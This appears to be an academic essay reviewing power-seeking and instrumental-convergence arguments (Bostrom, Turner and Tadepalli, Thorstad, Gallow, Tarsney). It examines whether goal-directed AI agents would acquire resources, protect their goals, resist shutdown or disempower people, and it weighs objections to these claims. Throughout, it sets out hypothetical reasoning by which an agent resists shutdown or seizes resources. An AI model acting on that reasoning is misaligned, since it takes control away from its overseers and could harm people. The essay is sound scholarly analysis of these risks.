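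Whether seeking resources or resisting shutdown helps a system depends on what its target demands, and whether the system can do either depends on the range of obstacles it can overcome. A tree can replace a lost trunk, but it can't stop someone from using a saw. A system that plans can prepare for obstacles that neither evolution nor a designer anticipated, so it might notice a saw or an off switch before anyone uses it. Neither the benefit of these steps nor the ability to take them depends on whether anyone could give the system a different target.

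Bostrom applied the argument to an agent whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. He wrote that in many situations the agent would have reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources" and to eliminate potential threats, possibly including people. Gallow replied that such an agent might prefer not to take time away from its calculations.

An example with invented numbers shows when each of them would be right. Suppose the agent calculates a billion digits a day and could double its speed by stopping for ten days to build equipment. It would catch up with its original schedule on day 20 and be ahead from then on. It should build the equipment if its goal is to calculate as many digits as possible in the long run, but keep calculating if its goal is to have as many as possible by day 15.

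### A model with one fixed goal

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved a result in 2015 that also applies to a single goal. In their model, as David Thorstad describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an agent moves resources between regions of a universe and tries to maximize the total value of all the regions. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and can increase the total by taking resources from it, then every optimal strategy uses that region's resources. The result holds for any particular set of values, so it doesn't require counting permutations.

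Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with regions made of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by converting a 1 in any region into a useless X, and can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Each region has a weight, which is the value the agent places on each 1 there. Suppose people live in a region with ten 1s, and another region has ten 0s and a weight of 1. If the people's region has a weight of 0, the agent converts all ten 1s there to fill the other region with 1s. It does the same at a weight of 0.5, since each exchange gains 1 and loses 0.5. At a weight of 2, it leaves the people's region alone.

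Thorstad objects that the agent's designers would presumably choose the weights, and could easily give the people's region a large one. The agent would then move resources into that region. The best reply is that a large weight isn't enough, because an agent that maximizes the number of 1s in the region may still arrange it in a way the people living there don't want. Both points apply to fixed-target systems, because the model concerns an agent with one set of values and doesn't address whether anyone can change them.

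### Useful steps that a system might not take

Bostrom infers from the usefulness of resources that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Gallow rejects that inference. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take, and he might fail. This objection also applies to fixed-target systems. The best reply is that acquiring resources would have few downsides for a very capable agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so we can't assume there would be few without knowing the agent's desires. When we do know the target, as with the pi calculator, we can sometimes work out the downsides.

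Thorstad's 2026 paper adds that even if agents are likely to pursue power, they may not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad would like to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The guardian of the chess set has no such values to restrain it because its goal is narrow. A fixed goal doesn't have to be narrow, and someone could build an agent whose unchangeable goal includes respect for other people.

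Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning requires an account of what it means for a step to promote a goal, and that existing accounts don't support a dangerous form of convergence. One kind of account uses probability, as the inequality above does, so we have to specify what the system would do otherwise. If a robot has to make a delivery on time, charging its battery makes success more likely than standing still does, but may make it less likely than leaving immediately would. This problem arises for a single goal as much as for many, but it is less serious when we know the system's options, because we can compare them directly.

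A fixed target may remove one instrumental goal. Omohundro and Bostrom also expected agents to protect their goals from change. An agent that wants more paperclips would try to avoid becoming one that wants fewer, because the change would probably lead to fewer paperclips. An agent that knows nobody can change its goal has no need to protect it. But if people dislike what the agent is doing, they can't correct it by giving it a new goal, so they may be more likely to switch it off. An agent that foresees this may have more reason to resist shutdown.

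Whether agents with changeable goals would protect those goals is also in dispute. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing either button makes it want only to press the other one, so the agent can't pursue its goal without changing it. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue more generally that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

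### What happens when goals are random?

Gallow also examines what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He assigns each possible world a random number for how well it would satisfy the agent. He assumes that every world's number has the same average, that it is equally likely to fall above or below that average, and that one world's number gives no information about the others.

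Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts in a one-off decision, even if one act preserves the agent and the other destroys it. With three or more acts, the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain result, a second leads to one of two equally likely worlds, and a third leads to one of four equally likely worlds, with no world shared between acts. If the values of the worlds follow a normal distribution, the agent chooses the first act about 38% of the time, the second 33% and the third 29%. The average value of several worlds varies less than the value of a single world, so the certain act is more often the best and also more often the worst.

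When an agent makes several decisions in a row, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave it more choices later. This partly supports Turner and Tadepalli's conclusion about Pac-Man, but Gallow doesn't equate having more choices with having power or resources. In a later reply to critics, he adds that acts leading to more choices also tend to leave more to chance. Since there is also a bias against leaving things to chance, the two biases conflict, and he doesn't know which would usually be stronger.

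Gallow attacks the premise that randomly chosen goals would usually favour survival and resources. His third assumption is that the value of one world gives no information about the value of others. A good reply is that this is unrealistic, because an agent that wants paperclips will value worlds with similar numbers of paperclips similarly. Gallow asks critics who reject his probabilities to say which ones they would use instead. His predictions about random desires don't apply to an agent with a known target, because we can compare its options by how well each serves that target.

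### Why some forms of power help every goal

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that earlier theorems depend on strong assumptions, but thinks there is some truth in instrumental convergence. He considers agents that maximize expected utility and defines the power of a position by the range of lotteries available to the agent there. A lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome.

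He first compares positions by inclusion, counting one as more powerful than another if it offers an agent every lottery that the other offers, plus at least one more. Whatever the agent's goal, it can do at least as well in the more powerful position, and for some goals it can do better.

A stronger condition makes the advantage certain. Suppose a weak position leaves three outcomes equally likely, while a strong position lets the agent move up to ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. If the outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the weak position has an expected utility of 5. The strong position has an expected utility of at least 6, because the agent can move ten points from the worst outcome to the best. The agent would accept a risk of almost 1 in 6 of getting the worst outcome to try to reach the strong position, since 6 × 5/6 = 5.

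The same reasoning works for any utilities that aren't all equal. Tarsney states his results for agents with random goals, but this result holds for each goal separately, so it also covers an agent with a fixed goal, as long as the agent maximizes expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others. It doesn't cover balls or trees, which don't choose between lotteries.

Tarsney's third definition does depend on uncertainty about the agent's goal. It lets us relabel the outcomes before comparing two positions, as Turner and Tadepalli do when they look for copies of A in B. Under this definition, random agents may be no more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one. In his example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap outcomes 1 and 2, the first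 of the two lower lotteries matches the upper one, so going down offers more. But the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. If the two preferences are equally likely, so are the two directions. If we know the agent's goal, we know which way it will go, and relabelling the outcomes adds no information.

Survival fits the definition of inclusion if a surviving agent can get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing. Free information also fits, because the agent can ignore it. Extra money, energy or computing power may meet the stronger condition if it helps whatever the goal is, though Tarsney says this involves a good deal of idealization.

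Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its value trivial. If power means the cost-free ability to achieve one's goals, it is valuable only in the way that cost-free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his own results also show that agents may take risks to become more powerful.

Tarsney acknowledges that real choices usually involve trade-offs, which is a more serious limitation. The milk agent could make a detour to fetch a faster vehicle, but then it couldn't deliver the milk within the next few minutes. Neither option includes the other, so the results don't predict which one it will choose. He expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This is plausible because an agent in a position to bring about almost anything would have almost every lottery that other positions offer.

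### From "most permutations" to "probably"

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem counts parameter settings, but a prediction requires probabilities. A simple calculation, which isn't in their paper, shows how the two are related. Let w_min and w_max be the probabilities of the least and most likely members of an orbit, and let r be w_max/w_min. If at least n times as many members favour B as favour A, then

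P(favours B) / P(favours A) ≥ (n × w_min) / w_max = n/r.

If every member is equally likely, r is 1 and the odds in favour of B are at least n to 1. For the earlier Pac-Man designer, whose choices had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02, r is 45. Since n is 2, the guaranteed odds are only 2 to 45. If n were 500, with the same r, the guaranteed odds would be about 11 to 1.

A large n is therefore informative only if r is much smaller. A commenter on the theorems described a game that rewards the player for quitting at one particular step. If the game has a million steps, more than 99.9% of the possible reward functions favour continuing past step 436. But a designer who wants the player to quit at step 436 can put the reward there, and the other reward functions don't make this any harder.

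Thorstad calls the omission of such choices from the theorems "designer neutrality". He argues that to predict what AI systems will do, we need to know which reward functions people will choose, not what would happen if they chose without judgment. His example of the old lady crossing the street makes a similar point about moral learning.

The best reply is that, as Krakovna and Kramar point out, several goals can fit the same training rewards, so designers may not control which one an agent learns. Spreading probability evenly over those goals is more plausible than spreading it evenly over all reward functions, though it is still a simplification. This reply needs evidence about how training selects goals. The earlier model by Turner and colleagues can't provide that evidence because, as Thorstad notes, it includes neither training nor value learning.

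The odds formula adds nothing for a fixed-target system, because the relevant probabilities are those of the different systems that might have been built.

### Thorstad's Dreamland

Another of Thorstad's objections concerns how an environment represents shutdown. Suppose an agent can either stay active, which lets it end up in any of 10 states, or enter a single shutdown state. If its reward function gives 1 to one state and 0 to the rest, 10 of the 11 possible reward functions favour staying active. Now suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with a region of 1,000 harmless internal states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. The agent might count sheep there, but it can never leave. About 99% of the possible reward functions now favour entering Dreamland.

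If agents would enter Dreamland, engineers can easily make them safe. If they would stay out because a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the original count isn't reliable either.

The best reply is to accept the second option but argue that many plausible goals depend on what happens in the outside world, not on how sheep are counted. An agent that wants paperclips can make more of them by staying active, and adding states to Dreamland doesn't change that. But this reply relies on a claim about which goals are plausible, so the count alone no longer supports the conclusion. The objection doesn't affect the argument about a single goal, because the guardian of the chess set has no reason to enter Dreamland, however many states it contains.

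### Understanding and moral motivation

Thorstad also objects that power-seeking theorems are meant to describe AI systems clever enough to take power from humanity, but model those systems with simple forms of reinforcement learning. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem partly avoids this objection because it covers any decision procedure that meets its formal condition. But the theorem doesn't show that a more sophisticated system would meet that condition, and Thorstad describes their prediction about advanced trained agents as a conjecture that needs a separate argument.

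A related objection is that the theorems leave out moral understanding and motivation. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. The model replied that it wouldn't infect people with tumours to speed up its research, which suggests that it could recognize what was wrong with the plan. But an answer about an imaginary situation is weak evidence of what a model would do in a real one, and a model could understand a moral reason without being motivated by it.

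If learning about morality changed what a system pursued, its target wouldn't be fixed with respect to that learning. A system with a fixed harmful target could understand that people object and use that understanding only to predict what they will do. But if its target already included moral limits, the same understanding would help it respect them.

### Turner's reservations about his own theorems

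Turner had doubts about part of this approach before he and Tadepalli published their paper. In an interview for AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, he said that maximizing an objective seemed an unnatural way to produce the properties people want from a powerful AI agent. A maximizing agent considers every outcome it could bring about and chooses the best. Turner's earlier work on optimal policies had studied this kind of reasoning.

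He later went further, saying that the earlier paper had wrongly treated reward as what a trained agent tries to get, and that the 2022 paper did the same to a lesser degree. He also came to agree with a critic who thought it misguided to reason about optimal policies at all. The critic argued that the best arrangement of neurons for human reproduction would probably have us born knowing an enormous amount, but that this doesn't help predict what people actually do.

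Turner rejects the premise that the policies that maximize a reward function are a good guide to what training with that reward produces. One reply is that some training algorithms provably converge on an optimal policy eventually, though this doesn't show that a system trained for a limited time will get close to one. A stronger reply is that reward can be the target for systems that use a reward function to plan their actions.

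Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that make decisions according to something they care about, such as the number of diamonds a choice would lead to. On this view, the relevant parameter is a utility function inside the agent, which may differ from the reward function used in training. His reservation therefore concerns how we infer an agent's goal from its training, and it doesn't affect the argument about a single goal when we already know the goal. If a trained agent plans ahead and wants as many diamonds as possible, it has a reason to avoid an early shutdown whenever more time would bring more diamonds, even if nobody could make it want anything else.
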